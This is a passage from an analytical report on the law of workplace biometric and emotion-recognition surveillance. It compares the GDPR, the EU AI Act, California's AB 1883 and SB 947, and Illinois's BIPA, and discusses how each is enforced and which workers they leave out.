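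Article 9 protects biometric data only when an organisation uses it to identify someone, a limit it does not place on health data. A face scan that logs a worker in is therefore sensitive data. Software that judges whether the same worker looks bored may fall outside Article 9, unless its output reveals something about her health.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office applied the British version of these rules in February 2024. Serco Leisure and several associated trusts were using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Serco argued that it needed attendance records to pay staff and comply with employment law. The regulator accepted that Serco needed the records but found the scans unnecessary, because identity cards or fobs would have been less intrusive. Serco had also presented the scans as a requirement for getting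 paid, without proactively offering an alternative.

The regulator ordered the organisations to stop using the scans for attendance and to destroy the biometric data within three months, except for any they legally had to keep, but it did not fine them. An employer could defend a heat alarm more easily than Serco could defend its scanners, since a fob can't detect overheating. The employer would still have to explain why shade, water and rest breaks were not enough.

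### Whether software can read emotions

Researchers can separately measure the physical effects of heat and fatigue, such as a raised core temperature or slower reactions. Feelings are harder to verify. Developers often train emotion recognition software on faces or voices that other people have labelled "angry" or "happy", so the software learns to predict how someone seems to an observer, which may differ from how that person feels.

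*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on facial expressions, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough to infer the feeling from the face. In the studies reviewed, angry people scowled in only about 30% of cases. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a headache.

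The software also makes errors. Dupré and colleagues (2020) tested eight commercial programs on 937 videos of people expressing one of six emotions. The programs chose the right emotion in 48% to 62% of the videos and did worse with spontaneous expressions than with posed ones. Some errors also differ by race. Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two programs. One rated Black players as angrier than White players, even after she accounted for how much they smiled. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous.

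It is easier to tell from a voice how agitated a speaker is than whether the feeling is pleasant, so software can confuse excitement with anger. Wagner and colleagues (2023) found that newer AI models had narrowed this gap, partly because they picked up the meaning of the words. But the researchers tested the models against listeners' ratings, not against what the speakers said they felt.

Pulse and sweat are no easier to interpret. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined about 200 laboratory studies of bodily responses and did not find a distinct pattern for each emotion. A racing pulse can come from fear, delight, coffee or a flight of stairs. Siepe and colleagues (2025) gave smartwatches to nearly 800 students in the Netherlands for three months and asked them several times a day how they felt. The watches' stress scores had almost no link with the stress the students reported.

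AI has improved considerably since most of these tests, and current systems probably match human labels better, but that would not solve the problem with the labels. HR Dive cites a University of Michigan researcher who described emotion AI's ability to measure emotions in 2025 as "controversial and contested".

Greater accuracy would reduce the risk that a manager disciplines a call-centre worker for anger she never felt, but it would also make emotion recognition more intrusive by revealing anger she had managed to hide. Supporters of a ban can therefore still defend it if the technology improves, but they have to argue from privacy rather than error.

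### The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not affect this ban.

The ban applies only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The prohibition itself does not mention biometric data, but the AI Act includes it in the definition of an emotion recognition system, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to such systems. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not identify anyone. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from a worker's face, voice, pulse or typing rhythm, but not from the wording of her emails. She would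 have to rely on data protection law for the emails.

The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states. Its preamble lists emotions such as happiness, anger and shame, but excludes pain and fatigue, giving the example of systems that detect tired pilots and drivers. Detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition either, unless the software goes on to infer how the speaker feels. An employer can therefore use a microphone that summons help when it detects shouting.

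In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly, excluding general monitoring of stress at work and systems for detecting burnout. The guidelines don't bind courts, and an employer might argue that stress is a physical condition or that it causes accidents. But if every claim about wellbeing counted as a safety reason, employers could avoid the ban by renaming the product.

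### What California's AB 1883 prohibits

California's AB 1883 prohibits employers from using a surveillance tool "that uses artificial intelligence on employees" to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state, or to collect neural data (enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026).

**The AI condition.** The law defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A program that has learned to recognize stress from thousands of recordings probably qualifies, but a wristband that vibrates whenever the pulse passes 150 probably doesn't, because it follows a fixed rule. This condition leaves a gap for neural data, because an employer could record workers' brain waves with a headset that contains no AI.

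The employer's purpose matters too. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that until 21 August the bill covered any AI tool "capable of" recognising emotions. That could have banned ordinary video software with an emotion feature nobody used. The final version covers only tools that an employer uses "for" a prohibited purpose. Employers may therefore buy a product with a stress feature if they leave that feature off, but workers will struggle to tell whether it is on.

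The law does not define "emotional state", so it is unclear whether stress or boredom counts. An early draft listed signals that emotion recognition might use, including facial expressions, tone of voice, gait, heart rate and skin conductance. The enacted version has no such list and does not require the AI to use biometric data, so it also covers AI that looks for anger in written messages, which the EU ban does not cover. Burger King's headset assistant probably complies if it only counts how often a cashier says "please", but it might not if it assessed whether she sounded friendly.

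The law defines neural data as information from "measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system", excluding anything inferred from non-neural information. Brain waves clearly qualify. Skin conductance might also qualify, because nerves control the sweat glands and psychologists use sweat as a sign of nervous activity. But an employer using a wristband could argue that it measures moisture on the skin and only infers what the nerves are doing. The employer's reading seems better, because otherwise almost any bodily signal, including a pulse, could count as neural data.

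AB 1883 does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two bans. This clause could be read broadly to exempt any tool an employer uses for safety, even one that infers emotions, or narrowly to confirm only that employers may still use tools that do neither of the prohibited things. Barnes & Thornburg adopt the narrow reading, while HR Dive describes the law as permitting surveillance tools to ensure safety.

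The bill's history partly supports each side. Until 2 July, the clause protected safety tools only if they did not use AI to draw inferences from emotions, gait or neural data. Legislators removed that condition, and the official summary then described safety as an exemption. In August they dropped the exemption from the summary but kept the clause's wording. The broad reading better fits the grammar and the removal of the condition. But it would let an employer defend emotion recognition by arguing that angry workers are dangerous, which would defeat much of the law's purpose.

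The law has no separate rules for gait or facial recognition. The April version of the bill would have allowed facial recognition only for unlocking devices and controlling access to secure areas. In May legislators narrowed the restriction to inferences that employers use to discipline or dismiss workers. On 2 July they removed it, along with bans on drawing inferences from gait and on inferring protected characteristics or legally protected activity, such as organising a union.

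Employers had raised practical objections to these provisions. A security camera can't switch itself off during a strike, staff surveys may ask about religion or disability with workers' agreement, and a warehouse might study how people walk in order to shorten their routes. Narrower wording could have dealt with each case. Instead, AB 1883 does not stop an employer from using gait analysis to look for signs of a bad back, although disability law may. It also does not address products such as a "union vulnerability index". The bill's union sponsors say the survey company Perceptyx said it could create one.

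AB 1883 applies to public employers and small firms as well as large companies, but not to independent contractors. It exempts some aircraft and defence work. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, so the total could be much higher if regulators count each employee or each use separately. Legislators deleted workers' right to sue on 13 August, so the enacted text does not include it, although accounts of the law conflict on this point. One sentence still says that an employee may recover a penalty, but does not explain how.

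### An example: one wristband and three scores

Suppose a foundry requires its staff to wear a wristband that records pulse and skin conductance. At first, the wristband's AI software reports only heat risk to supervisors. Later software updates add a fatigue score and then a stress score, using the same sensors.

HIPAA does not apply to any of these scores, because the foundry runs the scheme as an employer. The genetic information statute does not apply either, unless the foundry also asks about illnesses in workers' families. Under the other laws, the rules differ somewhat from score to score.

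| Law | Heat risk | Fatigue | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | Recording the pulse is probably a medical examination. Furnace work helps the foundry show necessity, but a rule for all staff is risky without evidence about each person. | The same problem arises. The foundry has a better case for crane operators than for office staff. | This is the hardest score to justify, because it may reveal an anxiety disorder and says little about whether someone can work safely. |
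| Article 9 of the GDPR, in the EU and UK | The score is health data. The foundry may be able to rely on its safety duties if cooling and rest breaks are not enough. | The score is probably health data. The safety argument works best for dangerous tasks. | The score is probably health data. A company doctor might use it in confidence, but a supervisor could hardly justify seeing it. |
| AI Act, in the EU | The ban does not apply, because heat strain is not an emotion. | The ban does not apply, because the preamble treats fatigue as a physical state. | The ban probably applies, since the Commission's guidelines rule out general stress monitoring. |
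| AB 1883, in California | The score is lawful unless a court treats skin conductance as neural data and reads the safety clause narrowly. | The score is probably lawful, though a worker could argue that exhaustion is partly emotional. | The score is probably unlawful as a measure of performance. If the foundry says it is for safety, the outcome depends on the safety clause. |

The foundry could avoid many of these problems by making the scheme voluntary and having the wristband vibrate without sending or storing any data. Supervisors could no longer check on a worker who ignored the alarm, but a colleague working alongside her could.

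### Whether to regulate the device or the inference

Rules on each inference work better than rules on wristbands, because they can allow a heat warning and prohibit a stress score from the same sensor. A ban on wristbands would stop the foundry's stress scores but also end its heat warnings. A rule that applied only when the foundry first handed out the wristbands would not cover the two later software updates. The AI Act and California's AB 1883 both regulate inferences, but the AI Act does so only for emotions, and AB 1883 only for emotions and neural data.

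Employers can object that general law already does this. The objection is fair in Europe, where the foundry would need a lawful purpose for each new score and probably a new impact assessment. It is weaker in the United States, where HIPAA does not cover the foundry and the ADA's limits depend on an uncertain definition of a medical examination. A separate American rule could require employers to justify each new inference about the body and forbid them from using safety data to discipline workers.

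Such a rule could still let a supervisor receive a fatigue alarm, as the truck study suggests she should. She needs to know that a driver should stop, but she doesn't need his pulse, his sleep data or the software's estimate of his mood.

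## Who can enforce the rules and who is left out

California's ban on emotion recognition will do little for the foundry's workers unless someone enforces it. Legislators can leave enforcement to public authorities, or they can give workers a private right of action, which lets an affected person sue without waiting for an official to act. Illinois allows private lawsuits under its biometric data law. California considered allowing them under its two new laws on workplace AI but removed them from both.

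### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and it was unclear who would get their data. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The company may not sell the data and must publish a schedule for destroying it.

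For employees, BIPA's consent rule works in practice much like a notice rule that requires a signature. The Act defines an employee's release as one signed "as a condition of employment", so an employer can refuse to hire anyone who won't sign. Under the GDPR, consent given on those terms would almost certainly be invalid.

Its remedies are much stronger. A person can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are higher, plus legal fees.

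Two rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court made these sums a serious threat. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written consent. The court held that she could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation. It reasoned that making people wait for an injury would defeat a law meant to prevent one, since nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint.

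*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) concerned a restaurant manager who had to scan her finger to see her pay slips and use the company's computers. The court held, four to three, that every scan without valid consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The majority said trial judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the law. The company later settled for $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before legal fees.

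The legislature amended the Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can recover once. Judges disagreed about whether the amendment applied to lawsuits already under way.

### How companies responded to the lawsuits

Employers clearly noticed the threat of private suits. Few people sued under BIPA in its first decade, but lawyers have since filed well over a thousand class actions, many of them about fingerprint time clocks. According to the manager who sued White Castle, the company first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect and shortly after the lawsuits began to multiply. Employers' lawyers now routinely tell clients to collect signed releases.

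That is evidence that employers do more paperwork, but not that they scan workers less, because an employer can comply with BIPA by handing out a form and keep using the same time clock. There is little systematic evidence on how many employers gave up biometrics instead. The clearest case of a company abandoning the technology comes from outside the workplace. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a BIPA suit over its photo-tagging feature, and in November 2021 it announced that it would shut down the feature and delete more than a billion face templates. Regulators were also pressuring the company at the time, so the lawsuit may not have been the deciding factor.

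Texas adopted a similar law in 2009 but let only the state attorney general enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state filed its first case under the law in 2022, also against Facebook's owner, and settled it for $1.4 billion. A public authority can therefore win far more than private lawyers do, but people in Texas had to wait 13 years for an attorney general willing to sue.

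### How California removed workers' right to sue

The California bill SB 947 restricts automated discipline and dismissal. As introduced, it allowed the state's Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors and workers to enforce it, according to *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Legislators deleted the workers' right to sue in June 2026, while the bill was before the Assembly's privacy committee.

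AB 1883, which covers emotion recognition and neural data, kept its private right of action for longer. An earlier version would also have let a union sue on a worker's behalf, according to the California Legislature's analysis. That could have helped workers who were afraid to sue in their own names. Legislators removed both rights in August.

They also weakened public enforcement, though less conspicuously. Until August, both bills required the Labor Commissioner to enforce them. The final versions only authorise her to do so, as the successive drafts on CalMatters show. If she doesn't act on a worker's complaint, the worker can't sue the employer under either Act and will find it hard to argue that the commissioner had a duty to act.

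The same legislature also passed a measure to limit some private claims under California's wiretapping law, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Reducing lawsuits had been a priority for employers and other businesses well beyond the two AI bills.

### What the Labor Commissioner can handle

The commissioner's office mainly enforces wage law, and it was already struggling to do so before it received these new duties. California's state auditor reported in 2024 that the office had a backlog of about 47,000 wage claims and typically took more than two years to decide one, although the law allows about four and a half months. The auditor blamed inadequate staffing and poor oversight. Federal labour inspectors are also short-staffed. In late 2023 the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the national minimum wage,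 had about 730 investigators for some 165 million workers.

The office told legislators that SB 947 might bring as many as 4,000 complaints a year. It estimated that investigating 285 more cases a year would cost about $5.1 million. These figures come from an Assembly committee's analysis that CalMatters reproduces. They concern a July draft that still covered independent contractors, so the final Act should generate fewer complaints. If the office investigated the same share of complaints under the final Act, it would investigate about 7% of them.

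Each investigation would cost nearly $18,000. At $500 per violation, a case would need at least 36 violations for the penalties to cover that cost. An agency doesn't have to recover its costs, but one with a long backlog has a reason to pass over a case involving a single worker fired because of a faulty score. Senate staff estimated that enforcing AB 1883 would cost about $2.5 million a year, equal to 5,000 penalties at the maximum rate.

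The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys can also bring cases, and they can seek punitive damages and legal fees on top of the penalties. But the state's Department of Justice told legislators it was unlikely to sue under SB 947. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff expected officials to pursue "only the most egregious cases", and presented this as reassurance for employers.

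Workers also need to know that they can complain. The notice that SB 947 requires after an automated dismissal must state that retaliation is illegal, but it doesn't have to mention the Labor Commissioner.

### Whether the Private Attorneys General Act fills the gap

An unusual California law, the Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA), may let workers back into court. It allows an employee who has suffered a violation of the state's Labor Code to sue on behalf of herself and her colleagues for the civil penalties that the state could have collected. She must first notify the state and her employer.

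SB 947 and AB 1883 are both part of the Labor Code and create civil penalties. The enacted texts that GovBuddy reproduces don't mention PAGA. Based on their wording alone, PAGA probably applies.

An employer could answer that legislators deliberately deleted private suits and named only public enforcers, so courts should not let workers sue through PAGA instead. Workers could reply that a PAGA plaintiff does not assert a right of her own. In *Arias v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court described such a suit as a substitute for one by the government. Workers have long used PAGA to enforce parts of the Labor Code that they cannot sue under directly, and legislators could have written an exception if they wanted to exclude it.

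The argument is a little stronger for AB 1883 because a leftover sentence lets "an employee" recover either a statutory penalty, which is paid to the employee, or a civil penalty, but not both. California's law on late wages draws the same distinction and refers expressly to PAGA. No court has ruled on either Act because neither is in force yet.

Even if PAGA applies, it restores only part of what legislators removed, because it provides penalties but not lost pay. Since a 2024 reform, workers have kept 35% of the money and the state has taken the rest. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before it received a worker's notice can usually limit its penalties to 15% of the full amount. The Orange County Business Council (2026), an employers' group, credits the reform with curbing abusive lawsuits. The reform also lets courts order an employer to change its practices, which could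 matter more to workers than their share of a $500 penalty. Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Tort Wars* (2026) reports that the 2026 session produced new laws affecting PAGA.

### An example: an employer with 1,000 workers

Suppose an Illinois employer makes 1,000 workers use a fingerprint clock without asking for their written consent. Suppose also that one California employer disciplines 1,000 workers based on a software score that nobody corroborates, and another uses AI to infer the emotions of 1,000 workers. The table shows how much each employer could owe, excluding legal fees and punitive damages.

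| Law | What counts as a violation | Amount for 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| BIPA since the 2024 amendment | One for each worker | $1 million if negligent; $5 million if reckless |
| BIPA under *Cothron* | Each scan, with two a day for 250 days | $500 million if negligent; $2.5 billion if reckless |
| SB 947 | One uncorroborated decision for each worker | $500,000 |
| AB 1883, counted by employee | One for each worker | Up to $500,000 |
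| AB 1883, counted by use | One emotion score for each worker on each of 250 days | Up to $125 million |
| AB 1883, counted by incident | One decision to switch the software on | Up to $500 |

The three figures for AB 1883 differ so much because the Act doesn't define a violation. Counting by employee seems the most natural reading, but the text doesn't settle it. The Illinois amounts could also double if the employer sent the fingerprints to a vendor without consent, since BIPA treats disclosure as a separate violation.

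If a worker enforced SB 947 through PAGA and won the full $500,000, the state would receive $325,000 and the 1,000 workers $175 each.

An employer deciding whether to comply will also consider how likely it is to be caught. If the commissioner investigated 7% of complaints and always imposed the full penalty, an employer that faced one complaint could expect to pay about $36,000, or $36 per worker. That is probably less than it would cost to have managers review 1,000 scores properly. The real risk would be higher, because 1,000 disciplined workers would probably file more than one complaint and investigators would be more drawn to a large case. In Illinois, one former employee with a lawyer can bring a class action on behalf of all the affected workers.

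Public enforcement can be stronger than this. The Dutch regulator fined Uber over automated decisions and the French regulator fined Amazon, both under a law that ties the maximum penalty to a company's worldwide turnover.

### The dispute over private suits

Employers' main complaint about BIPA is that its penalties bear no relation to harm. White Castle's workers knew they were scanning their fingers, and their case did not depend on anyone having stolen or misused the data. In the first BIPA case to reach a jury, truck drivers sued the railway company BNSF over fingerprint scans at its freight yards. The jury found 45,600 reckless violations, and the judge awarded $5,000 for each, a total of $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million. With that much at stake, a company may settle a weak claim rather than risk a trial, and lawyers take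 a share of the settlement.

CalChamber's coalition made a similar argument against SB 947, warning of "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". The objection was reasonable when applied to the original bill, whose key terms were vague. But legislators' analyses still quoted it in August, two months after workers' right to sue was removed from the bill.

Worker advocates reply that agencies don't have the staff to enforce these laws, as the commissioner's figures suggest. They also point to retaliation. Bernhardt and colleagues surveyed 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York for *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (2009). Of those who had complained to their employer or tried to form a union, 43% said they had suffered illegal retaliation. A class action lets one person, often a former employee, act for colleagues who are afraid to complain.

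SB 947 bans retaliation, but a worker who suffers it would have to rely largely on the same overstretched office. AB 1883 has no such ban, although general California law protects people who report violations.

Private suits are also limited, because many American employers require staff to sign arbitration agreements that rule out class actions. The US Supreme Court upheld such agreements in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), though they do not bind public agencies. Private lawyers also prefer violations that are identical for every worker and easy to prove, such as a missing consent form. The case of the hypothetical call-centre agent dismissed over her score depends on facts specific to her, and $500 would not pay for a lawyer to investigate them.

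Illinois's experience is therefore a better argument against multiplying penalties by the number of scans than against letting workers sue. A legislature could allow private suits but limit each worker to one recovery, as Illinois now does, and give employers a short period to correct paperwork errors. It could also reserve larger awards for people who lost pay or a job. Illinois's rule requires little of employers, but the state has a powerful way to enforce it. Employers can more easily ignore California's rules, even though those rules are more demanding.

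### Workers outside the rules

Even a well-funded agency can't help people whom a law doesn't cover. The table compares the Illinois law with the two Californian ones.

| Group | BIPA | SB 947 | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Temporary agency staff | Covered against any company that collects their data | The agency is covered, and so is a client that controls their hours or conditions | The agency and its client are both covered |
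| State and local government staff | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Union members | Usually have to use the union's grievance procedure | Covered unless their contract validly waives the Act | Covered |
| Workers managed through a vendor's software | Can sue a vendor that collects their data | Only the employer is liable, unless the vendor also controls their work | The same |

BIPA protects any person, so the BNSF drivers could sue even though they did not work for the railway. California's bills were similarly broad at first. Employers objected that a contract between two businesses is not a job, and that a platform may have to cut off a fraudulent seller immediately.

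Some people whom a company calls contractors may still qualify as employees. Under both SB 947 and AB 1883, to employ someone means to "engage, suffer, or permit" her to work. California courts have read those words broadly, and state law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. A delivery driver on a fixed route might be found to be an employee, but she would have to fight over her status before anyone considered the software. Proposition 22 prevents most app-based drivers from making this claim.

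Temporary workers face a different problem because two companies share control of their work. A warehouse may run the scanners while a staffing agency issues the warnings. AB 1883 names the client company as an employer. SB 947 names only the labour contractor, but it also covers the client through its general definition of an employer as anyone who controls wages, hours or working conditions. The client could also avoid a formal dismissal by telling the agency not to send a worker back. Officials may struggle to find the companies involved. A 2026 proposal to make staffing agencies register with the state stalled, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2026 Legislative Update* (2026).

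The California laws benefited public employees, though counties and cities objected to them. The counties argued that most of their staff already have union contracts and a constitutional right to due process before dismissal. That is a fair point about dismissal, but due process does not stop an employer from inferring an employee's mood. PAGA may be less useful to these workers, because in *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (2024) the California Supreme Court held that a public hospital authority did not owe PAGA penalties for the violations alleged in that case. Public employees are also not covered by BIPA, by California's consumer privacy statute or by the National Labor Relations Act. The National Labor Relations Act also excludes farm workers, domestic workers and independent contractors.

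### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all these state laws, in whole or in part, and technology companies want it to. Khan and Bernhardt describe the prospect as especially worrying for unions, because states have long led on labour standards.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge in court state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws by statute.

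Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the Californian Acts stand unless Congress or a court displaces them. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as saying that Trump had promoted "self-regulation" to technology executives the day before Newsom signed the bills.

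If Congress overrode state AI laws, the effect would depend on how it defined AI. The House's 2025 text also covered automated decision systems and defined them in almost the same words as SB 947, so SB 947 would probably have been unenforceable for ten years. AB 1883 would have been even more likely to be blocked, because it applies only to tools that use AI. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions would also have been at risk.

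Older, more general laws would have been safer from the House text, which spared laws that treat AI like any other technology. BIPA applies to a fingerprint clock whether or not it uses AI. New York's notice law covers any monitoring of email, and California's quota law applies even when a supervisor tracks work on paper. Legislators often limit a bill to AI to reassure employers that it won't affect ordinary tools, but this makes the law easier to override at the federal level. A rule against disciplining anyone based on a score that no one has checked, whatever produced it, would be harder to override.
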